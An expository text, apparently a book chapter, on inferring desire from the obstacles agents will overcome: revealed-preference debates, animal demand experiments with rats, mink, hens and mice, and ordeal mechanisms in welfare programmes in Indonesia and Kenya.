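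Economists still disagree about how general the gap is. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap disappeared for mugs when they trained participants in the pricing procedure and let them practise. So some of the original gap may have come from people who misunderstood the task or sold as if they were haggling.

If the gap is real, an observer has two thresholds for the same mug. People may want a mug more once they own it, or they may want it as much as before but find losing it worse than not getting it. We can't tell which from the prices alone. We saw that Ana's thresholds fall when a friend visits, because her evening at home improves. Judging by the mugs, a threshold can also depend on whether the agent sees going without as a loss, even when the final outcomes are identical.

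### Measuring a park by the drive

Some goods have no price that an observer could vary. Entry to a public park may be free, but visitors still have to travel there. The *travel-cost method*, which the economist Harold Hotelling suggested to the US National Park Service in 1947, uses the cost of the journey as the price.

Suppose a park's only visitors come from four towns with equal populations. Petrol for a return trip costs nothing from the nearest town, and €10, €20 and €30 from the others. In a year, 300, 200, 100 and 0 people visit from the four towns. If people in all four towns like the park equally and respond to an entry fee as they do to the cost of petrol, a €10 fee would reduce visits from the nearest town to 200, the number who now come from the second town at that cost. Visits from the second town would fall to 100, and nobody would come from the other two. Total visits would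 fall from 600 to 300.

We can also estimate what the park is worth to its visitors beyond what they spend on travel. The pattern implies that the 300 visitors from the nearest town would each pay between €0 and €30 more. If those amounts are spread evenly, they gain €15 each on average, or €4,500 altogether. The 200 from the second town gain €10 each on average, and the 100 from the third €5. The total is €4,500 + €2,000 + €500 = €7,000 a year.

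This method uses facts about several people in place of counterfactuals about one. The observer estimates what residents of the nearest town would do if the trip cost €20 by looking at residents of the third town, for whom it already does. This assumes that the towns are alike. If keen walkers move house to be near the park, some of the fall in visits with distance comes from differences in taste, and the observer will overestimate how many people a fee would keep away. Part of the cost of the trip may also be for something other than the park, since some visitors enjoy the drive through the hills and others are on their way to see a relative. Finally, the observer has to put a price on the hours that people spend in the car, and that price may differ a good deal between a pensioner and a plumber.

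### Choice, belief and preference

All of these methods depend on what people think they are choosing. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably wrongly predict what he will eat next. We can infer a preference from a choice only if we also know what the person believed about the options. Beck traces this *argument from belief* to Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman.

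Beck argues against the claim that preferences *are* patterns of choice. If they were, a complete record of choices would be enough to identify them, without any information about beliefs. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether. In his view, its defenders turned a reasonable wish for economics to be testable into a demand that economists never mention subjective states. He thinks game theory shows the mistake especially clearly. Beliefs matter there because the outcome of a game depends on what other players do. If Martha drives to the coast and Maia turns out to be in the mountains, we can't tell what Martha wanted unless we know where she expected Maia to be.

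Berneman (2016) goes further in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, arguing that choices wouldn't reveal preferences even if we could take beliefs as given. Sen's best-known objection, which also isn't about beliefs, is that people sometimes act out of commitment, choosing an option they expect to leave them worse off than another available one. Such a choice is poor evidence of what would make the person's own life go better.

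Choices can at least provide evidence about beliefs. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, adapt the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure for this purpose. A person names a number q between 0 and 1, and the experimenter draws another number r at random. If r is below q, she gets a bet on tails, which pays $1 with probability 1 − r if a coin lands tails. Otherwise she gets a bet on heads, which pays $1 with probability r if the coin lands heads. If she thinks the chance of tails is b, her chance of winning is b(1 − r) with the bet on tails and (1 − b)r with the bet on heads. The bet on tails is better exactly when r is less than b, so her best answer is q = b.

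Köszegi and Rabin imagine someone who names 0.55 as the chance of tails after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. She seems to believe that a fair coin is "due" to change sides. After six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. Each time, she attaches the blueberries to the side she thinks is more likely, so we can infer that she prefers them. If we ignored her mistaken belief, she would seem to have an odd preference for matching berries to coin flips.

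This still assumes that she cares equally about money whichever way the coin lands. Köszegi and Rabin argue that every inference from choice to preference needs some assumption that no choice could test. In their deliberately absurd example, someone who always picks cake over a painful death might still, as far as her choices show, be happiest if others imposed the death on her without asking. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both an agent's preferences and its degree of rationality from its behaviour without further assumptions about what counts as rational. For example, a man who walks 6 km to a dull concert may love dull concerts and plan well, or he may hate them and plan badly.

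### A defence of the behavioural reading

The practical reason for still identifying preferences with patterns of choice is that choices are most of the evidence economists have. Thoma adds that this behavioural reading lets economists work without assuming a particular account of how minds make decisions. They can apply the same theory to agents that decide in very different ways, and a new finding in psychology or neuroscience needn't overturn it.

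Thoma's strongest argument concerns how finely economists must describe options. She imagines someone who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she wants steady nerves for an important meeting. To treat her choices as consistent, an economist must give her preferences over options such as "tea before an important meeting" and "coffee on a relaxed day". Thoma doubts that such detailed preferences are the mental states people mention in everyday explanations. They make more sense as a summary of what the drinker would choose.

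Beck replies that economists can have most of these advantages without behaviourism. He points to *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between a creature's circumstances, its other mental states and its behaviour. Like a behaviourist, a functionalist can leave open what goes on inside the head, but can still say that Martha drove for three hours *because* she wanted to see Maia. If wanting to see Maia were only a pattern in Martha's choices, that explanation would be nearly circular, since the drive is one of those choices.

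Beck's reply seems right for everyday explanations such as Martha's, but Thoma's point applies to the obstacle measure whenever we divide goals more finely to make thresholds consistent, as we did with Carla's concert. Users of the measure don't have to choose between the two positions, because they can treat a threshold as evidence of a desire as long as they also find out what the agent believed she would get.

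### When a threshold measures understanding

A recent theoretical result shows how much a threshold can depend on an agent's beliefs. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) consider someone who has picked one of two options and ask how much she would need to be paid to switch to the other. Economists often use this payment to measure the strength of her preference, but in the paper's setting it ranks situations by how well she understands the choice.

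Suppose one of two closed boxes holds a prize worth 10 units of utility to Ana and the other is empty. With no information, she picks at random and expects 5 units from either box, so she would swap without compensation. If she has a hint that is right 80 per cent of the time, the box she picks is worth 8 units on average and the other is worth 2, so she needs 6 units of compensation to swap. If she knows where the prize is, she needs 10, though she values the prize equally in all three cases.

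Chambers and colleagues prove a general formula. If W is the utility she can expect from choosing with the information she has, and W₀ is what she could expect from choosing at random, the average payment she needs is

2 × (W − W₀).

For the hint, this gives 2 × (8 − 5) = 6.

Confidence can fall even as expected utility and the payment needed to switch both rise. In another of their examples, one option is certainly worth 1, while the other has a 2 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. Someone who can't tell them apart has an even chance of picking the one that turns out better. If she learns which is which, she should take the gamble, because it is worth 2 on average. Her expected utility then rises from 1.5 to 2, and the payment she needs to switch rises from 0 to 1, but her confidence that she has picked the better option falls from 50 per cent to 2 per cent.

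The result depends on strong assumptions. The person has only two options, and no reason to favour either before she gets any information. She updates her beliefs correctly, chooses whatever has the higher expected utility, and understands the question about payment perfectly. The researcher can measure the payment in units of utility, which is a fair approximation for small sums of money but not for large ones. Most importantly, her preferences stay fixed and only her information changes, so any difference in the payment must come from information.

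Outside that setting, people differ in both tastes and information. If Ana wants €10 to swap her concert ticket for one to see another band, and Ben wants only €6 for the same swap, Ana may care more about the music, or she may have heard both bands when Ben hasn't. To check, an observer could play Ben both bands' music and ask him again.

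## What animals will work for, and how their demand is measured

Rats can't say how much they would pay for something, so in the 1920s psychologists at Columbia University built a standard apparatus that put a real obstacle in their way. In *Animal Motivation* (1931), Warden traces the principle to John Lubbock, who in 1882 recommended testing animals by placing an obstacle between them and something they wanted. Warden also quotes a 1922 paper by Morgan that comes close to stating the obstacle measure, arguing that we can measure the strength of a tendency by how much inhibition it takes to overcome it.

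### The Columbia obstruction box

The box had three compartments in a row. A rat started in the first, and the thing it wanted was in the third: food, water, a rat of the opposite sex, its own litter or, in one experiment, a box to explore. The middle compartment had a ten-inch tunnel with a floor of copper wires that shocked the rat as it crossed. Warden's team used the same current, 0.047 milliamperes, for every rat and every goal.

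Each rat first crossed four times with the current off, to learn what was on the other side, and then once with the current on. The experimenters then counted its crossings for 20 minutes. After each crossing, they allowed it only a nibble of food, a lick of water or a brief contact with the other animal before lifting it back to the start. A rat that ate its fill on the first visit would have had little reason to cross again, however hungry it had been at first.

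These are some of the averages:

| Rats | In the third compartment | Crossings in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers that had had earlier litters | Their litter | about 22 |
| Females in oestrus | A male | 14.1 |
| Males, one day after mating | A female | 13.5 |
| Males | A box to explore | 6.0 |
| Males, one day after mating | Nothing | about 3 |
| Females between periods of oestrus | A male | 1.3 |

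Because the shock never changed, these scores don't measure the strongest shock an animal would accept. A mother that crosses 22 times will evidently take 22 shocks for 22 short visits to her litter, but we can't tell whether she would take a single shock twice as strong.

Rats also scored above zero when they had no obvious reward or need. Male rats crossed about three times to reach an empty compartment, and rats that had just left a cage full of food crossed 2.7 times for more food. A score of about three may therefore reflect only restlessness or curiosity. Henry Nissen, who ran the exploration experiment, thought a score of six suggested a drive to explore but didn't prove one.

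Warden wanted to rank the drives by their highest scores. That means comparing mothers with males, and, as with Ana and Ben, the same current may be less unpleasant for a nursing mother than for a male. Visits also differed in length, up to a limit of 30 seconds. A hungry rat can take its nibble faster than a male responds to a female, so it has more time left for crossing. Warden thought this made little difference, because rats with a strong drive responded promptly whatever the goal was.

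### Weighted doors

Later researchers mostly replaced shocks with effort. In 1987, Duncan and Kite reported that hens about to lay would push through a weighted door, walk through water or face a blast of air to reach a nest box. They judged the hens to be about as motivated to reach the nest as they would be to eat after 20 hours without food. A comparison with food is useful because the weight of a door is hard to interpret by itself.

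The best-known study of this kind is by Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*. Fur farms keep mink in small wire cages with a nest box, although wild mink swim, dive and patrol long territories. In their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, the researchers describe giving each of 16 farm-raised mink an ordinary farm cage with seven extra compartments. Six held a pool of water 20 centimetres deep, a raised platform, a second nest site with hay, novel objects that changed daily, toys, and a plastic tunnel, and the seventh was empty. The doors to the compartments carried no weight for one week, 0.25 kg for another, and so on up to 1.25 kg.

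The pool ranked first on every measure of value the researchers used, including the heaviest door a mink would push for a visit and the total weight it pushed. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, the mink pushed 17 per cent more total weight to reach the pool than to reach the hay, which came second. If a mink still pushed the heaviest door available, the experiment could not measure its limit, so total weight gives some information that the heaviest door pushed may miss.

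The researchers also shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. It rose by 50 per cent when they had no food and by 34 per cent when they couldn't reach the pool. Shutting them out of the hay or the empty compartment produced no rise. This is independent evidence that the pool mattered to them, though there are several reasons for caution:

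- The manuscript calls the difference between the effects of food and the pool non-significant, but the statistic it gives (t = 2.47, with 14 animals) would normally count as significant. One of the two is presumably a slip.
- Cortisol isn't specific to suffering. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*, point out that hormones of this type also rise during mating. In the mink, the rise was larger in animals that became more active.
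- These mink had got used to a pool and then lost it, while a mink on a farm has never had one. As with the coffee mugs, losing something may be worse than never having had it.

When a mink has to push open a weighted door to reach a pool, it pushes once per visit and can then stay as long as it likes. It can therefore respond to a heavier door by making fewer but longer visits. If we count only visits, it will seem to want the pool less, even if it swims for just as long in total.

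### Making each reward cost more than the last

An experimenter can find a threshold in a single session with a *progressive-ratio schedule*, which William Hodos introduced in 1961. A rat presses a lever for food, and each reward requires more presses than the one before. Suppose the first reward takes 5 presses, the second 10, the third 15, and so on. If the rat completes 40 presses for its eighth reward but gives up before completing 45 for its ninth, its *break point* is 40.

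The break point is a threshold for a rat that has already eaten eight rewards and pressed the lever 180 times. The rat might have pressed 60 times for the first reward, when it was hungry and rested. The size of the steps matters for the same reason. If the number of presses required rises by one at a time, the rat has to press 820 times and eat 40 rewards to reach the same break point. It may well be full before then, and an observer comparing the two sessions would wrongly conclude that its appetite was weaker on the second day.

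One way to limit this problem is to use very small rewards, as Warden did. Another is to keep the work required for each reward fixed within a session and raise it between sessions, so that the animal is in roughly the same state at the start of each one. The results give a demand curve.

### What a demand curve adds

An animal's preference when little effort is needed may be a poor guide to its preference when more is needed. Baldwin reported in 1979 that pigs with a light switch kept the lights on for 72 per cent of the time. When they had to hold their snouts in a beam to keep the lights on, they did so for only 0.5 per cent of the time, so their desire for light seems to have been weak.

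In a lever-pressing experiment, the price is the number of presses per unit of the good, such as a milligram of a drug. Researchers can raise it by requiring more presses or by giving a smaller dose. *Elasticity* is the percentage change in the amount taken divided by the percentage change in price. If the price rises by 10 per cent and the animal takes 20 per cent less, elasticity is −2. *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption* (Newman and Ferrario, 2020) gives estimates of −0.4 for cigarettes and −3.8 for soft drinks, so people cut back much less on cigarettes than on soft drinks when the price rises.

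Elasticity usually changes along the curve. The total work an animal does is the price multiplied by the amount it takes. While elasticity is between 0 and −1, the amount falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so total work goes up. Once elasticity drops below −1, total work goes down. The animal therefore works hardest where elasticity is −1. Researchers call the price at that point the *maximum price*, or Pmax, and some also call it the break point. Both names are confusing because the animal may keep working at much higher prices.

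To draw the curve, researchers most often use an equation that Hursh and Silberberg published in 2008:

ln Q = ln Q₀ + k × (e^(−α × Q₀ × C) − 1)

- Q is the amount the animal takes at price C.
- Q₀ is the amount it would take if the good were free.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.
- α fixes how quickly consumption falls as the price rises. A smaller α means that the animal keeps up its consumption at higher prices.
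- k fixes how far consumption can fall. At very high prices the curve levels off at Q₀ × e^(−k).

In this section, k describes the range of the curve, whereas in earlier sections it was the cost weight. Researchers usually give k the same value for all the animals they compare.

### One rat's demand for cocaine

Newman and Ferrario fitted the equation to one rat's intake of cocaine. With k set to 4, the best fit was Q₀ = 0.4 mg and α = 0.00948. At a price of 50 presses per milligram, α × Q₀ × C is 0.19, and e^(−0.19) is about 0.83. The equation then gives

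Q = 0.4 × e^(4 × (0.83 − 1)) ≈ 0.2 mg.

So at this price the rat takes half of what it would take for nothing, and makes about 10 presses to get it. We can do the same for other prices:

| Price (presses per mg) | Amount taken (mg) | Total presses | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.345 | 3.4 | −0.15 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 10.0 | −0.63 |
| 94 | 0.120 | 11.3 | −1.00 |
| 200 | 0.048 | 9.5 | −1.42 |
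| 2,000 | 0.007 | 14.7 | −0.02 |

The rat's total work is supposed to peak at about 94 presses per milligram, where it still takes 30 per cent of its preferred amount. The last row shows a fault in the equation, which implies more total work at 2,000 presses per milligram than at this supposed peak. Real consumption must eventually reach zero, because no rat can press a lever a million times in a session, but the fitted curve levels off above zero.

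The fault also makes it hard to choose k. Since real consumption has no lower level to settle at, researchers can't measure k from one, and they usually set it by a rule of thumb. Newman and Ferrario fitted one rat's data four times, with k at 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the largest α was more than three times the smallest.

*Essential value* corrects for most of this. Its formula is

1 / (100 × α × k^1.5),

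which for the curve above gives 1/(100 × 0.00948 × 8) = 0.13. If we apply it to all four fits, the results run from 0.129 to 0.145, a difference of only about 12 per cent.

Essential value also doesn't depend on the unit used to count the good. Suppose a rat earns pellets in groups of three. If we count single pellets instead of groups, Q₀ triples, but C, the number of presses required per unit, falls to a third. The product Q₀ × C, which is the number of presses the animal would need to get its whole preferred amount, stays the same, and so does α. A high essential value therefore means that an animal keeps taking most of its preferred amount when that amount requires many presses, whether the amount is large or small.

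Newman and Ferrario propose a different curve, which does fall to zero:

Q = Q₀ × [1 + (C/P₀)^b]^(−a/b)

P₀ is the price around which the curve starts to bend, b sets how sharp the bend is, and a is how steep the curve becomes afterwards. All three are fitted to the data. The maximum price is P₀/(a − 1)^(1/b), so it exists only if a is greater than 1. In one of the 90 sessions analysed, the fitted curve had no maximum price.

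Even with a better curve, different measures can rank animals differently. One of Newman and Ferrario's rats made at most 41.6 presses at any price, and another made at most 33.6. But the maximum price, multiplied by Q₀ to remove the effect of units, was 60.8 for the first rat and 100.8 for the second. The first rat worked harder at its peak, while the second persisted to a higher price for its preferred amount.

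### Food and heroin

The measures can also give different results for which of two goods an animal wants more. In *A common limiter circuit for opioid choice and relapse*, Heinsbroek, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) measured 27 rats' demand for food and then for heroin. A food reward was three 45 mg pellets, and a heroin reward was an infusion of 0.04 mg. The researchers raised the number of presses required for each reward in steps, from 1 to 100 for food and from 1 to 1,000 for heroin.

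When rewards took little work to get, the rats took more food than heroin. But as the work required increased, they cut back on food sooner, so heroin had the higher maximum price and the higher essential value. The researchers tested each difference with a paired t statistic, which divides the average difference by its uncertainty. The t values were 4.9 for consumption when little work was required, 6.3 for maximum price and 7.5 for essential value. Chance alone would very rarely produce t values that large in 27 rats, but the values don't measure the size of the differences.

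It is tempting to conclude that the rats wanted heroin more, but the comparison is uneven in several ways:

- **The size of a reward.** If the researchers had given one pellet at a time instead of three, the rats would probably have stopped working for food at a lower number of presses per reward. The maximum price of food would have changed without any change in appetite.
- **The length of a session.** Rats had one hour to earn food and three hours to earn heroin. A rat that presses 20 times a minute can earn at most 12 food rewards in a session at 100 presses each, but 36 infusions of heroin at the same price.
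- **The alternatives.** The rats had free chow in their home cages, so a rat that refused to work for pellets could eat later. It had no other source of heroin.

Essential value corrects for the size of the reward but not for the other two. Heinsbroek and colleagues also report a "normalized" maximum price, which was again higher for heroin. They say they divided Pmax by Q₀, while Newman and Ferrario multiply the two. Only multiplication cancels the unit of reward. If we count single pellets instead of groups of three, the product stays the same, but the quotient shrinks to a ninth.

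The researchers then let 24 of the rats choose between the two rewards at three presses each. On average they chose heroin about half the time. Eleven rats chose heroin on more than 60 per cent of trials, and six chose food that often. The two groups didn't differ in maximum price or essential value for either reward.

Heinsbroek and colleagues suggest that choice may reflect cognition and the demand measures motivation, but they describe this as purely theoretical. A simpler possible explanation is that each choice required only three presses. The rats' demand for food and heroin differed most when both required many presses, so more of them might have chosen heroin at 50 presses each, a choice the experiment didn't include. Researchers who study addiction in people use the same kind of curve and have the same reason to ask at what price a preference holds.

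### Elasticity and consumer surplus

The mink researchers used another measure, *consumer surplus*, which is how much more a good is worth to an agent than what the agent gives up to get it. The €7,000 that visitors gained from the park is an example. In a 2003 theoretical paper, Kirkden, Edwards and Broom compared consumer surplus with elasticity as measures of motivational strength and favoured consumer surplus.

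An invented hen shows how the two can come apart. She has to push a door to reach a nest and another to reach a dust bath, and we record her daily visits as we add weights:

| Weights on the door | Visits to the nest | Visits to the dust bath |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

As weights are added, up to four, the hen keeps visiting the nest just as often, so her demand for it has an elasticity of zero. Her visits to the dust bath fall with each added weight. By this measure, the nest is a necessity for her and the dust bath is a luxury.

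To find the surplus, we add up how much each visit is worth to her. She still makes two visits a day to the nest when its door carries four weights, so those visits are worth at least 4 each, or 8 a day. For the dust bath, three visits are worth at least 4 each, three more are worth 3 each, three more 2 each and the last three 1 each, which makes 30. If neither door had weights, she would gain nearly four times as much each day from the dust bath as from the nest.

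Elasticity doesn't capture this because it measures only percentage changes. If the hen visited the nest 20 times instead of twice, whatever the effort required, elasticity would still be zero. Consumer surplus is closer to the obstacle measure because it estimates the threshold for a whole day's access. If a single effort opened the dust bath for the day, the largest effort she should accept is roughly 30.

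But nobody has seen her make that effort. The most she does for the dust bath in one day is 18 (nine visits at two weights, or six at three). We get to 30 by adding what she did on different days, which is correct only if every unit of effort is equally burdensome. If pushing gets harder as she tires, she would refuse the offer at 30. The ranking also depends on treating a day's supply as the thing she wants, because a single visit to the nest is worth 4 to her, while an average visit to the dust bath is worth 2.5.

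### Testing mice where they live

Many demand tests take an animal out of its cage and put it alone in an unfamiliar apparatus for an hour, often at a time of day when it would normally sleep. Any of these conditions could lower its willingness to work. Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, avoided them by connecting the home cage of 12 female mice to a test cage through an automatic gate. The gate let in one mouse at a time and identified it by an implanted chip, so the mice could live together, work whenever they liked and still be measured individually.

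A mouse could open a door to a drink in one corner of the test cage by poking its nose at a sensor. The number of pokes required started at one and rose by one every day. In another corner, a different drink always required one poke. Each time a mouse made the required pokes, it could drink for ten seconds. The test ended for a mouse when it failed to make the required pokes two days in a row.

The mice worked hardest to avoid quinine, which is very bitter. With quinine as the easier drink to get, 10 of the 12 were still making the 64 pokes required for plain water when the researchers stopped the test. With water as the easier drink, the most pokes any mouse made to get the alternative was 22 for apple juice, 18 for almond milk and 13 for the stronger of two sugar solutions.

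In one test, both corners offered plain water, yet mice still made up to seven pokes for water they could have had for one. Biologists call this *contrafreeloading*, which means working for something that is available free or nearly free. The mice evidently found the work itself, or visiting the corner, rewarding.

Kahnau and colleagues use seven pokes as a benchmark, as we might use three crossings for the obstruction box. If the appeal of working adds the same amount to every threshold, we can subtract seven from each, which leaves 15 pokes for apple juice and 11 for almond milk and raises the ratio between them from 1.2 to 1.4. The correction is rough, since a mouse may enjoy its first few pokes and dislike the rest.

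These tests also show that elasticity alone can be a misleading measure of motivation. The researchers fitted a straight line to each demand curve on logarithmic scales, so the slope of the line is the elasticity. It was −0.79 for water when the other corner also offered water for one poke, and −1.62 for almond milk. By that measure, the mice were more strongly motivated to get the water, even though they could have had the same water for one poke.

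When a drink required one poke, the fitted lines correspond to about 106 drinking visits a day for almond milk and 15 for water. The lines don't cross until about ten pokes per drink, and no mouse made more than seven for a drink of the water. So the lines give more visits for almond milk at every poke requirement at which the mice worked for both drinks. Demand for the water was less elastic mainly because it was low to begin with.

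In the home-cage test, the other mice have to wait while one is in the test cage, although Kahnau and colleagues found no sign that particular mice kept the rest out. Visits that required more pokes also took longer, about 16 seconds for one poke and 64 seconds for 64, so a mouse that stopped poking may have disliked the time as much as the work.

### When there is nothing better to do

An animal in a bare cage may work harder for almost anything, because it gives up very little by going elsewhere. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, describe the lives of many laboratory animals as routine, predictable and short of new stimuli, and think that some animals experience something like boredom. Kahnau and colleagues suggest that their mice worked for water partly because they had little else to do.

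Boredom can't easily explain differences between goods in the same cage, though. In an experiment by Chris Sherwin, which Kahnau and colleagues describe in their 2020 review, mice had to press a switch to reach a running wheel or one of two systems of tunnels. As each visit took more presses, they visited the tunnels less but the wheel just as often. The mink, too, could have relieved boredom in any of six furnished compartments, but they still worked hardest to reach the pool.

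The pool may have ranked first partly because the researchers offered no substitute for it. A mink that found the door to the toys too heavy could do something similar with the novel objects, but there was no second pool. If the researchers had provided two pools and only one compartment with things to chew, demand for each pool would probably have been more elastic.

The right alternative to offer an animal in a test depends on what we want to find out. A farmer deciding whether to add a pool to a bare cage needs to know how hard mink in bare cages will work to reach one, and the effect of boredom should count toward that measurement. The same measurement would be a poor guide to how much a mink wants to swim when it has a large enclosure to explore.

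## Why the same obstacle weighs differently on different agents

A mink that pushes open seven doors uses the same muscles on each, but the same fee or queue may burden two people differently. If the cost weight k, the burden of one unit of the obstacle, differs between them, they can stop at the same point while wanting the thing to very different degrees.

### What changes the cost weight

A €20 fee may be several days' food for a poor person and hardly noticeable to a rich one. But income alone doesn't determine how much a euro matters. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) point out in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* that extra money probably matters more to someone who needs expensive medical treatment than to a healthy person with the same income. The burden of losing time varies too. A retired man in a queue may lose only a dull afternoon, while a single mother may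 have to pay for childcare.

When agents differ in skill, whether they also differ in k depends on how we measure the obstacle. Suppose an accountant needs ten minutes for a form that takes a poor reader three hours. If we count forms, the accountant has a much lower k. If we count minutes, the two may have the same k, but the poor reader faces an obstacle 18 times as large. Either measure works, as long as the observer doesn't record "one form" for both and treat the burdens as equal.

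Tiredness and mood change k from one day to the next. Ana would normally walk 6 km to a concert and 2 km to a library. If she sleeps badly and each kilometre becomes twice as burdensome, her thresholds fall to 3 km and 1 km. If she just likes the band less, only the concert threshold falls. Comparing the two thresholds helps us tell a change in k from a change in one desire. It doesn't help if a low mood makes everything half as appealing, because that also gives 3 km and 1 km.

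### A fee and a queue

Suppose Rosa, who is poor, and Victor, who is rich, equally want a place on a free evening course. Suppose also that we can measure their utility in the same units, and that the only burden of queueing for a place is lost pay.

| | Rosa | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the course | 120 | 120 |
| Burden of losing €1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hourly pay | €5 | €40 |
| Burden of an hour in the queue | 20 | 40 |
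| Highest fee each would pay | €30 | €120 |
| Longest queue each would accept | 6 hours | 3 hours |

An observer who charges a fee will wrongly conclude that Victor wants the course four times as much as Rosa does, and one who makes them queue will wrongly conclude that Rosa wants it twice as much as Victor does.

A queue doesn't always favour the poor. If a euro mattered ten times as much to Rosa as to Victor, an hour's lost pay would be a loss of 50 units to her, and she would leave the queue after 2.4 hours, before he did. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues) makes the same point about welfare programmes, where the rich lose more money from time spent applying but the poor may lose more utility.

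If the prize is €100 in cash, neither a fee nor a queue shows how much Rosa and Victor want it. Each would pay any fee below €100, however much a euro matters to them. Rosa would queue for up to 20 hours and Victor for up to two and a half, but those limits are €100 divided by their hourly pay. The value of a euro affects both the prize and the lost pay, so it cancels out. The longest time someone would queue for cash therefore indicates how much they earn, which may be useful to a government looking for poor people.

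### Burdens that governments impose on purpose

Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that a welfare programme can sometimes do more good by making its benefits harder to get. A government wants to help the people who would gain most, but it often can't observe need, and people who need less help may pose as needy. An *ordeal* is a burden that applicants must bear to qualify and that helps nobody directly. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from health care.

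Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of utility from a benefit and another would gain 10. If applying involves an ordeal that takes 11 units from either applicant, the first would still come out 89 units ahead, but the second would end up 1 unit worse off. Only the first would apply, so the government doesn't need to ask either of them about need.

Restrictions can even help the people who bear them. In another example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, the government taxes a high earner to pay a low earner, but the high earner could work less and claim the payment himself. With no limit on what recipients earn, the government can pay at most 1.25 before the high earner is tempted to do this. Capping recipients' earnings at 3.6, which is less than the low earner would choose, makes claiming less attractive to the high earner, so the payment can rise to 1.575. The low earner's utility rises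 slightly, from 3.45 to 3.50.

The example of the 11-unit ordeal assumes that k is the same for both applicants. If the first is ill and the burden is 120 units for her but only 5 for the second, the wrong one applies. Nichols and Zeckhauser recognised this and wrote that ordeals sort people better when the burden is lighter for those who gain more. *Strategic Sorting*, Zeckhauser's later paper on health care, describes people who value care more as "presumed" to be more willing to bear the burden. Field studies in Indonesia, Kenya and the United States show that this presumption is sometimes wrong.

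### A small burden that kept richer households away

For *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government on a programme that pays poor families about $130 a year for six years and aims to reach roughly the poorest 5 per cent. Officials can't easily observe how much a household consumes, so they estimate it from about 30 questions, such as what type of roof the house has and whether the family owns a motorbike.

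The researchers randomly assigned 400 villages to two procedures. In half the villages, officials visited likely candidates at home and enrolled those who passed the test. In the other half, families had to travel to a registration site and queue to take the same test. Applying cost the average household about $1.70 in time and travel.

In the villages where families had to apply, 61 per cent of households at the 5th percentile of consumption applied, compared with 39 per cent in the middle of the distribution and 10 per cent at the 95th percentile. Families who received the money in these villages consumed 21 per cent less per person than recipients in the home-visit villages. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to receive it as those in the home-visit villages.

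The researchers' model suggests that poor households were more likely to apply mainly because they had a better chance of passing the test, rather than because they wanted the money more or their time was cheaper. The poorest households had up to about a 40 per cent chance of passing, while a household in the middle had 3.6 per cent. A year's payments were therefore worth up to $52 on average to a poor applicant, but less than $5 to one in the middle. Many richer households seem to have decided that the trip wasn't worth making.

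If the main reason had been that poor people earn less per hour, a longer trip should have deterred the rich more than the poor. The researchers also randomly varied the distance to the registration site. A longer trip reduced applications but deterred rich and poor about equally.

Distance can even weigh more on the poor. Suppose a poor man walks a kilometre in 15 minutes, while a richer neighbour covers it in three by bus. Once the neighbour has paid the fare, an extra kilometre costs him less in lost pay than it costs the walker, unless he earns more than five times as much. However, *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, found in simulations that differences in travel didn't explain the result.

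### Paying with money or with errands

Something close to the case of Rosa and Victor happened in Kenya, where Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016), in *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism*, compared ways to distribute chlorine for treating drinking water. J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya* describes the design. The researchers recruited 1,118 parents of babies aged 6 to 12 months at four clinics and assigned them at random to three groups:

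- Parents in the first group could buy up to five bottles on the spot at half price, about $0.15 each.
- Parents in the second group received 12 vouchers, one for each month, which they could exchange for free bottles at a local shop or the clinic.
- Parents in the third group received a large free bottle at the clinic and another at home a few months later.

In the half-price group, 52 per cent bought a bottle. In the voucher group, 85 per cent used at least one voucher, but parents redeemed only 40 per cent of all the vouchers. Three to five months after the clinic visit, the researchers tested the drinking water in people's homes and found chlorine in 12 per cent of homes in the half-price group and 34 per cent in the free-delivery group. Dupas and colleagues report that, compared with free delivery, vouchers reduced the amount of chlorine handed out by 60 percentage points but reduced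 the share of homes with treated water by only one point.

Richer households were more likely to buy the chlorine, while poorer households were more likely to redeem vouchers. We can't tell from either result alone who wanted clean water more, because the rich would seem to want it more if we measured desire by willingness to pay, and the poor would if we measured it by willingness to run an errand.

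The 12 per cent figure probably makes the price look worse than it was. Most buyers took only one bottle, which lasts about a month, so they would have had to buy more at the full price by the time of the home visit. The comparison between vouchers and free delivery doesn't have this problem.

Vouchers may have worked well partly because redeeming one takes effort similar to that of using chlorine. A parent has to remember to do both and think both worth the trouble. Parents who let their vouchers expire might also have left a free bottle unused.

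### When the burden falls on the people in need

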